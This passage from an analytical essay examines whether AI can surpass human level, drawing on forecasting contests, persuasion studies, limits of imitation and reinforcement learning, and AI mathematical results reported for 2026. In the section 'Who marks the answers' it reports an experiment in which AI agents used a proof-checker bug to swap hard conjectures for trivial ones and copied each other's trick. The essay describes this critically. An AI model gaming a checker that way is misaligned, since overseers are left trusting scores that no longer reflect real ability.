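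Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 did better than those prices. None reliably beat the market once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This could be because both they and the market were near the limit of forecasting accuracy, because the best humans and machines relied on the same prices, or because there were too few questions to detect a small advantage.

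The forecasting site Metaculus has compared teams of bots with teams of professional forecasters on the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises the results and gives the bots' score against the professionals, where zero would mean that both teams did equally well.

| Quarter | Bot team's score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
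| First of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

Professional forecasters beat the bots in every contest, though only narrowly in late 2024, and these contests ended before the newest models existed. In May 2026 Metaculus still ranked its professionals above every individual bot, about 16 points ahead of the best model. If past progress continues in a straight line, simple bots will catch up around June 2027. Human forecasters may also improve with AI help. In a trial with 991 people, those with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant forecast 24 to 28 percent more accurately.

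Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not get meaningfully ahead of human forecasters. *AI is not normal technology* considers this prediction nearly falsified because AI is closing in on the superforecasters. That is premature, since AI could match them without contradicting the prediction. However, any expectation that machines would stay clearly behind good individual forecasters has proved wrong.

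The trend can't continue indefinitely. In October 2025 the superforecasters' score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, was 0.081, and the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, a system level with the superforecasters would reach zero in about five years. A score of zero requires predicting every event with certainty. If progress slows only well below 0.081, people were not near the limit. If it slows at 0.081, it will be hard to tell, even with good data, whether the cause was chance or the lack of better examples.

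### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is thinner, and most of it tests an easier task. *AI is not normal technology* cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponent, was more persuasive than human debaters in most one-on-one debates. This counts against the idea that ordinary people argue about as well as anyone could. But the people GPT-4 debated risked nothing by changing their minds, and the human debaters it was compared with were not necessarily trained persuaders.

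Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about the earlier tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some only measured whether people said they believed a claim after talking to the AI. Others measured whether people would make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without persuasion.

*AI is not normal technology* also points to suicides linked to conversations with chatbots, and to a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. If the chatbots contributed, then what a machine tells people can lead to terrible harm. But the cases don't establish how much the chatbots contributed, or whether a manipulative person would have had less influence. To test the prediction, researchers would have to let AI and skilled human persuaders try to talk similar people into the same act against their own interests,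 and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve that if the act could seriously harm them.

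## Whether training on human work holds systems at human level

Chess and Go programs could surpass human champions because the rules determine the result of every game, no matter who plays. Language models first train on text that people wrote, and people then grade much of the models' output. If a model learns only from these sources, it isn't obvious how it could become better than people.

### What prediction and grading reward

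Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. For each word, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each word, even if what they write is wrong. Suppose 70 percent of the people who answer some question online make the same mistake and the rest answer correctly. A model that matches those percentages has an average penalty of 0.88 bits, compared with 3.05 bits for a model that gives the right answer a probability of 95 percent and the mistake 5 percent. Training therefore pushes the second model back towards the mistake.

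But prediction doesn't hold a model exactly at the writers' level. Someone who writes "8,051 = 83 × 97" may have started with the two factors and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,051 to predict the rest, which is harder. Scientific papers often report in a few words results that took researchers years to find. Predicting those results perfectly would require abilities that no writer had. In practice, a model can improve its predictions in much easier ways, such as learning facts and style, and nobody knows how much of this extra ability training on text produces.

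In a later stage of training, human graders compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to produce the preferred kind more often. People can often recognise better work than they could produce, so grading can make a model somewhat better than its graders. A grader who picks the better answer 90 percent of the time favours it by 80 percentage points. At 50 percent, the grades carry no information about quality, though the model may still learn to produce whatever impresses graders, such as length or confidence.

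### A vote among weak players

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model trained only to imitate players can outplay them. They took about a billion online chess games, selected those by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a small language model on each selection. The training data contained only moves and results, so the models had to learn the rules from the games. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at weak settings.

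The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. By the Elo formula, a 500-point lead means scoring about 95 percent against the best players in the training data. The models managed this only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses something other than its favourite. If the model gives move *i* a probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays that move with probability

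$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for human players. If three possible moves have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.25 raises the most likely move to 87 percent. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most likely move.

Always playing the favourite move amounts to a majority vote among the players. If each player finds the right move in a position 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three players is right 65 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 is right 98 percent. Zhang and colleagues proved that without a lower temperature, a perfect imitator of a random mix of players can't beat the best of them, because an average can't exceed its highest member. They also found that most of the improvement came from a small share of positions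 where avoiding a blunder matters a great deal.

If two thirds of the players fall for the same trap, adding more voters makes the mistake more certain. If no player would consider some brilliant sacrifice, its probability is zero at every temperature. (A real network gives every move some probability, but a low temperature shrinks the small ones further.) The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data. Their experiment shows that an imitator can beat its teachers, but all three models remained far below master level.

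Language models may gain more from this effect because people know different things. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model imitating a group of experts can outperform each of them when each is reliable in one area and guesses elsewhere, since the guesses scatter and the reliable expert's answer stands out. A model could then match the doctor on medicine and the lawyer on law, and so outperform any single person across both. That would meet some definitions of superintelligence that count breadth, but the model wouldn't be better at medicine than the best doctor.

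### Go without human games

In 2017 DeepMind made the cleanest comparison between training on human examples and training on an objective score. It compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, with a network of the same design trained to predict strong human players' moves. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

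AlphaGo Zero could improve without a better player to copy because search gave it better moves than its first guesses. Before each move in training, the program explored about 1,600 continuations, guided by its neural network. Training then taught the network to pick the resulting move without searching, so the next search started from better guesses. Game results exposed mistakes in the search, since a search that misjudged a position would lose.

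Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve in a similar way, by using extra computing power to produce better answers and then training on them. They caution that current models' performance levels off fairly soon as computing power increases. For most of what people ask language models to do, there is also no way to judge answers as reliable as the result of a Go game.

### Models that learn from their own output

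Without a reliable score, training a model on its own output can make it worse. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in 2024 by fine-tuning a small language model on Wikipedia text, training the next model on its output, and repeating the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. If a phrase appears in one sentence out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of missing it. If it does, the next model can't learn the phrase, and neither can any model after it. Progress beyond human level would need nearly the opposite, since the best ideas are rare.

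The damage depends heavily on whether the original text is discarded. Shumailov's team found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the human data in every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, analyzed a simple statistical model. They found that the error after ten generations is ten times that of the first if new output replaces the old data, but only 1.55 times if it is added to the old data, and in that case it never exceeds about 1.64 times.

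Keeping the old data prevents decline, but improvement requires a way to select better outputs. In 2023 Singh and colleagues had models write solutions to mathematics and programming problems, kept only those that passed an automatic check, and trained the models on them. The models improved more than they did when trained on human solutions, but stopped improving within a few rounds. Genewein and colleagues mention both lines of work as reasons to expect that a shortage of human text may slow progress without stopping it.

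### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same kind of selection is now a standard part of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, so no human has to judge the work, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what the base model (the model before this training) could already do.

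They usually measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. A model that solves a problem on 1 percent of tries has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20 percent of tries and problem B on 1 percent, and training changes these rates to 80 percent and 0 percent. Average accuracy on a single try rises from 10.5 to 40 percent, while pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent. Training can therefore make a model far more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve.

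Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on a single try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base and trained models each got 25 of the hardest ones right at least once. The researchers checked the reasoning by hand and found it valid for 24 of the base model's 25 and 23 of the trained model's.

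Some replies held that the training had been too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve, because it favours methods that already work, and then widens the range if it continues long enough. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries, rose early and then levelled off, while its single-try accuracy kept climbing. The two papers disagree about when the range widens, but both contradict the idea that this training can only narrow it.

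Training on separate skills often doesn't teach a model how to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved many of the skills it targeted, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if earlier training had included chains of two. Its results conflict with those of another study, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the training.

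The newest measurements find that training only slightly expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, which already reasoned at length before answering. When outputs were limited to a short length, much of the apparent improvement came from trained models finishing within the limit. On one group of problems where training had helped, the trained models scored 68 percent and their base models 44 percent, but the base models reached 80 percent when allowed longer outputs. Problems that the base model got wrong on all eight tries added at most 2.1 points to the trained models' scores. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed just 3.5 percent of them as new capabilities.

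Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that training raised single-try accuracy from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and cut the share of problems left unsolved after 256 tries from 5.5 to 3.1 percent. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge. That is true for most of the problems, but the drop in unsolved problems is hard to describe as only sharpening what the model already knew. The study is small, so the drop could be partly chance.

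A small share of word choices can account for much of the improvement from training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose score on 120 hard competition problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 percent with training. They had the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's word wherever the two differed, about 4 percent of the time. That alone brought the score to 18.4 percent. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.2 percent. With 256 tries, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 percent, so the base model still had useful variety that training had removed.

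The distinction between new ability and better reliability matters less on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each right 80 percent of the time. It completes the proof about once in 70,000 tries, so even 256 tries would almost certainly all fail. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds on 36 percent of tries. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete a proof that was practically impossible for it before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that practice on problems a model can solve can enable it to solve ones it previously could not.

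A limit set by the base model isn't necessarily a human limit either. Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would contain the right argument given enough tries. Most of the evidence also comes from small open models working on problems that people have already solved, so it can't show where the largest systems will stop improving.

Researchers can more reliably expand the range of problems a base model can solve by giving it outside help. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, adds new patterns of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training with a teacher's guidance on problems near the model's limit raised both single-try accuracy and pass@256. But the most capable model has no stronger one to learn from. This is the clearest case of progress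 being harder without a better example, and it applies wherever a model is the best available, even if it is still worse than people.

### Models with no knowledge of later discoveries

Competition problems have known solutions, so they don't test whether a model trained on human work can produce a new scientific idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Modern models can't be used for this test because their training data includes general relativity.

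*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates the problem. It tested whether a model could identify which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence. In one pair, Einstein's relativity did so, while Lorentz's theory kept the aether. The model was right in 87 percent of trials when the names were visible and 48 percent when they were disguised; guessing would give 50 percent. Even with the names disguised, it always identified relativity, because the formula was recognisable.

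*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931. Given a few example programs and 100 tries at each problem, models trained on such text could write some working code in Python, a language from the 1990s. The correct programs went beyond anything in the training text, but only slightly. All were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, a model turned a program for encoding a cipher into one for decoding it by replacing a plus sign with a minus.

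They propose testing whether such models can anticipate later inventions, such as the helicopter or Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but haven't reported doing so. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the Chinese science journalist 张 (2026) describes a more direct attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. Hla trained a model only on text from before 1900, then gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and descriptions of experiments that later led to quantum theory. One of its outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its output imitated the language of old physics without following the argument.

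Later knowledge can also slip into the training data through wrong dates or modern introductions to old books. Levine's model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by measuring a model's surprise at 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Without leaks, surprise should be higher for events after the model's cutoff, and it did rise around that point in the models tested. But leaks can be present even in data that looks clean, which makes a success hard to trust.

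A failure is also hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Scanning errors make that text less useful. In their experiments, a model learned only 30 percent as efficiently from uncorrected scans as from human transcriptions. Nobody can yet build a model from historical text that is comparable to the best systems of 2026, so the failures to date would be expected even if current methods had no ceiling at human level.

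Artificial worlds avoid both problems, because their designers can invent laws that no text mentions. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits in many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to predict orbits, but the researchers could extract only a wrong law of gravity from it, and a different one for each system. A training signal that rewards only prediction does little to favor one law for all systems, so the failure may be due more to the signal than to the method.

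### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote Genewein and colleagues' report, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental. His hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier" holds that computation alone can't produce basic new concepts, because that requires an agent who has experiences and connects symbols with physical reality. On this view, current models absorb concepts such as force and cause from people who have already made that connection. The models could then become superhuman in speed and memory while still using only human concepts.

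Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only the science known before Newton. They think such a model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If so, the rapid rise in test scores may reflect mastery of what people already know, and progress could slow once there is no more of it to learn.

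No person would meet the standard set in the thought experiment. A genius from 1650 locked in a library wouldn't have found general relativity either. It came 228 years after Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, following work by generations of mathematicians and many experiments. A fair test would use a large group of models that can build instruments, test ideas and pass on what they learn, and nobody has run a test like that.

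In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein's case is difficult for a different reason. Einstein had very little data that contradicted Newton, so he couldn't have found general relativity by looking for patterns in observations. Nor could he have deduced its starting assumptions, since deduction has to start from assumptions. Zahavy thinks language models can do both kinds of reasoning but lack a way to invent explanations, and proposes giving them realistic simulations of the physical world. His argument identifies a part of science that current training hardly rewards, but it doesn't establish that such training can't produce the ability, since people also invented explanations with brains that evolution never selected for physics.

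The strongest claim for such a barrier is already hard to defend. AlphaGo Zero developed its own understanding of Go without human games, although the rules gave it the board and stones as ready-made symbols. An AI system has also disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan considers the disproof real conceptual progress because it introduced new abstractions on a small scale, though it also combined existing ideas. It is not yet known whether AI can introduce concepts as basic as force.

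Genewein and colleagues suggest that learning through interaction with the world could overcome the barrier. That would bring a different delay, because chemical reactions and biological experiments take time however fast the AI is. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that if AI could find hidden laws in artificial worlds but still made no great discoveries in ours, the remaining laws of physics might be too complex or too hard to test.

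### Who marks the answers

Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of scoring work beyond human level the evaluation problem. Nobody has a useful measure of general intelligence, which would have to cover many kinds of work, give frequent feedback, and remain accurate when no person could produce or check the answer.

Imperfect measures become more dangerous as systems get better at exploiting them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. The apparent success no longer reflected mathematical ability, and training a system on those scores would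 have made it better at cheating.

One proposed solution is to let AI systems test each other, for instance by having one set problems for another to solve. Competitive games work this way, since a stronger opponent makes the test harder. In science, developers could reward new results directly, but these are rare and may take years to confirm. Human graders can also use AI assistants to find errors they would have missed, though they then need a reason to trust the assistants.

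### Where the signals stop

Predicting human text and pleasing human graders are the training signals most likely to become less useful around human level. That limit is less exact than the term "human level" implies, because a model can combine the knowledge of many experts, and graders can recognise work they couldn't do themselves. But neither signal reliably favours a correct idea that no writer has had and no grader can recognise.

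A proof checker, a stopwatch or the result of a game has no such limit. These signals stop helping only when the model succeeds too rarely to learn from them. If it succeeds once in a million tries and developers allow it a thousand, it has a 0.1 percent chance of getting any reward. The point where this happens depends on the model, its computing budget and the difficulty of the problems. It could be below human level in one field and far above it in another, and developers can move it by setting easier problems first.

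Most valuable work mixes the two kinds of signal. In AI research, a computer can measure how fast a program runs or how well a new model predicts text, but choosing which idea to test for a year takes research taste, and the results of that choice arrive slowly. Training could therefore take AI well past the best people at writing and optimising code while its choice of research directions improves more slowly. The lack of human examples would then slow AI research mainly in the decisions that are hardest to score.

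## What frontier AI systems have done beyond human experts

During 2026, AI systems proved, or helped to prove, theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades, and in one case for 167 years. The systems had few finished proofs to imitate. Some of these results go beyond what a whole field had achieved in years of trying. Others go beyond what a single expert could do, or are results that people could already have produced, but that AI produced faster and more cheaply.

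### Why mathematics suits AI

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are usually too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use software such as Lean, a language in which a proof compiles only if each step follows. Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so it can certify an argument that no person understands.

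A checker also makes an unreliable system useful. If a system proves a theorem on only one try in 100, nobody will want to read all its attempts to find the correct proof, but Lean can check them automatically.

Checking a proof in Lean takes care. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions: whether the formal statement means what the theorem says in words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean, which has had at least one. A passage from the post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), shows why the third question matters. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For one conjecture open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary.

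Even so, Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody has yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have failed.

### From small improvements to a Millennium problem

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test keeps the versions that score best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about three quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. The improvements were small, and they were on problems where a computer could score every attempt.

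A year later AI was doing the work of a good research mathematician. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) describes AI results comparable to papers in professional journals, but no major breakthroughs. Some of the results took a day instead of weeks or months. In May Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of Erdős's problems on its own, according to Lean's website, and OpenAI's model disproved his unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the disproof the first historically significant proof from an AI model. It went beyond what people had found in 80 years, but mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks, so it was not far beyond what they could do.

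Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a clear case of AI exceeding human experts only in speed. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the original proof in the 1990s, and Buzzard was leading a project to write a more modern version in Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model finished a formal proof first, in September, by following a 1995 exposition.

That month OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The model proved that smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the question had been open for roughly 90 years. As many as 10,000 copies of the model, working at once, found the proof in about 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*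 (2026). They wrote some 130 billion tokens, which would take one person over 2,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

The achievement goes beyond what the field had done, but two people had come close. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems with commercial AI tools for almost a year. They had a breakthrough in August, before OpenAI started.

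### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts average compute use at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

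The success rate was 9 percent, and no mathematician has ever solved that share of a list of 4,000 open problems. The release far exceeds any single expert in breadth and speed. Whether it exceeds a whole field has to be judged problem by problem, because some had attracted decades of work and others very little.

The Unique Games Conjecture had attracted a great deal of attention since Subhash Khot posed it in 2002. In a unique game, each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell games in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied from games in which hardly any can. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. For the problem of splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, a method from the 1990s guarantees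 about 87.8 percent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area usually encode each possible value as a long string of bits, then check it in a few random places. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the standard ones. She also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and still suspected that a more natural proof exists.

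People were making progress here too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. But the AI did more than work faster than people, because it found a strange new construction that solves a problem specialists have studied for 24 years. This is some evidence against the strongest form of the abstraction barrier, though a new code is a much smaller step than a concept like force.

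### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. If it is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, which is about 38 billion, is wrong by at most about a million. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper.

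The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally verified never to accept a false proof.

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis exceeds everything the field had achieved in 167 years, but a person and a machine produced it together. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in a simpler mathematical setting, then moved it to one that might let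 him combine two ideas. He says Claude made an important suggestion near the end. In September, OpenAI's model had tried the problem without such a guide and failed, during the same 88 hours in which it solved Navier–Stokes.

One person may also have found a proof without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models soon found problems in it, and Williams (2026) says in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that mathematicians are still working through it.

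### Lattice cryptography

On 30 November, Anthropic published four cryptography papers by an internal Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm for attacking certain puzzles of the kind used in lattice systems, which hide a message behind a geometric puzzle that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The algorithm solves them in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the puzzle's size but far more slowly than exponentially. For a puzzle of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial formula gives 10³⁰ steps and an exponential one 10³⁰¹.

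The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack doesn't break the lattice standards the United States has adopted, though the group expects the attack to improve.

Cryptographers had a strong incentive to find such weaknesses. The United States spent eight years choosing its new standards, while rival teams tried to break each other's proposals. An attack they all missed therefore goes beyond what the field had achieved, at least for the puzzles it covers. It is also a less selective sign of ability than a famous theorem, because three of the four results favoured the systems under study.

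### The pace before and after the human record

It is harder in mathematics than in chess to see whether progress slows once AI has beaten the human record. Most theorems are either proved or not, so there is no score to track, but a few problems have a numerical result that can be improved.

| Problem | Best human results | AI or AI-assisted results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for multiplying large matrices (lower is better, 2 is the limit) | 2.3755 in 1990, 2.3713 by 2024 | 2.25 in October |
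| Size of determinant needed to express an *n* × *n* permanent (a higher proven minimum is better) | About *n*², since 2004 | About *n*³ in October, more than any fixed power of *n* in November |
| Greatest possible distance of the Riemann zeros from the critical line | Nothing better than 1/2 | 3/8 by October, 0 in November |
| Highest known rank of an elliptic curve | 28 in 2006, 29 in 2024 | 32 by November |

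People took 34 years to lower the matrix multiplication exponent by about 0.004. One of OpenAI's October papers lowered it by a further 0.12, using what Aaronson calls a completely different approach.

The permanent is the most informative case, because AI first beat the human record and then beat its own. A permanent is a determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus. Determinants are easy to compute, and mathematicians wanted to prove that a permanent can only be rewritten as a much larger determinant. The human bound had stood for 22 years when OpenAI raised it from the square of *n* to the cube. Seven weeks later, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports, Anthropic proved that the determinant's size must be at least

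$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

for some constant *c*. The exponent on the right keeps growing with *n*, so the bound eventually overtakes the square, the cube and every other fixed power. The result settles Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic cousin of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof, with a slightly weaker bound, later the same day.

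None of these series shows a slowdown at the human record. But they are short, and the labs trained stronger models and spent more on computing over the same period. The series also come from problems on which AI succeeded, and nobody keeps a comparable list of records that AI matched but failed to improve.

The size of a numerical gain doesn't measure how hard it was to achieve, either. One of the October papers gives an algorithm that multiplies *n*-digit whole numbers in time proportional to *n*(log *n*)^*c*, where *c* is just below 1. Aaronson, half seriously, puts *c* at 0.9999999999999. The algorithm breaks a barrier from the 1960s, but with that value of *c*, the formula saves less than a trillionth of the work for numbers with a billion digits.

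In mathematics, AI went from good to better than any human much faster than informed people had forecast, moving from journal-level results in April to the Riemann hypothesis in November. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls expecting in January that the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years.

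### Whether this is the missing example

The 2026 systems now help developers build AI that proves theorems beyond the best mathematicians, in the same ways that the human brain helps them build AI up to that level. They show that it is possible, put an upper bound on the resources needed, and provide a design to study and good work to imitate. The average October result took three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Willison's price estimate implies that the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI's real costs are unknown. Developers can inspect these models, copy them and train them further, none of which anyone could do with a great mathematician's brain. They can also train new models on the Lean-checked proofs.

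The Navier–Stokes episode suggests that an example may help mainly by prompting a lab to try. OpenAI launched its effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of its researchers. The rumour contained little information about how to solve the problem, but it led the company to fund the attempt. Willison asks whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists may now set off millions of dollars of spending to get there first. If examples help mainly in this way, a lab that is willing to spend anyway is at little disadvantage without one.

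The comparison with Alpöge and Buckmaster's year of work can't settle this, because OpenAI had a stronger model. The company also said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out.

There are good reasons not to treat these systems as an example of far higher intelligence. The Navier–Stokes agents were extremely numerous and fast, so their success mainly supports Bostrom's collective and speed forms of superintelligence. Quality superintelligence would require something like the advantage people have over chimpanzees. No chimpanzee can learn calculus from a human teacher, but Moshkovitz expects her field to learn a lot from the new proofs. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will probably need years to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If they still can't understand it after decades of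 trying, that would be much better evidence of quality superintelligence.

The systems also depend heavily on human mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This dependence is a weak objection to calling the results superhuman, since human mathematicians depend on the same literature. Gasarch jokingly suggests that most mathematicians, like AI, combine known ideas and write them up badly. The dependence is a better objection to extrapolating from the results, because a system might slow down once it has used up the connections hidden in existing work.

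AI has shown that one superhuman skill is possible, up to the level it has reached. There is still no example above that level, and there will never be one above the best system of the day. But in April 2026, AI developers also had no example of the results achieved in November, and that didn't hold them back for long.

### Where the same systems fall short

Several of the hardest problems were still open in late November: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI had published partial results on the two conjectures.

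Quanta Magazine treats the elliptic-curve record as an example of AI's current limits. An elliptic curve's rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from 29 to 32 by taking a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 further than people had, not by finding a better one. Whether ranks have an upper limit is still unknown.

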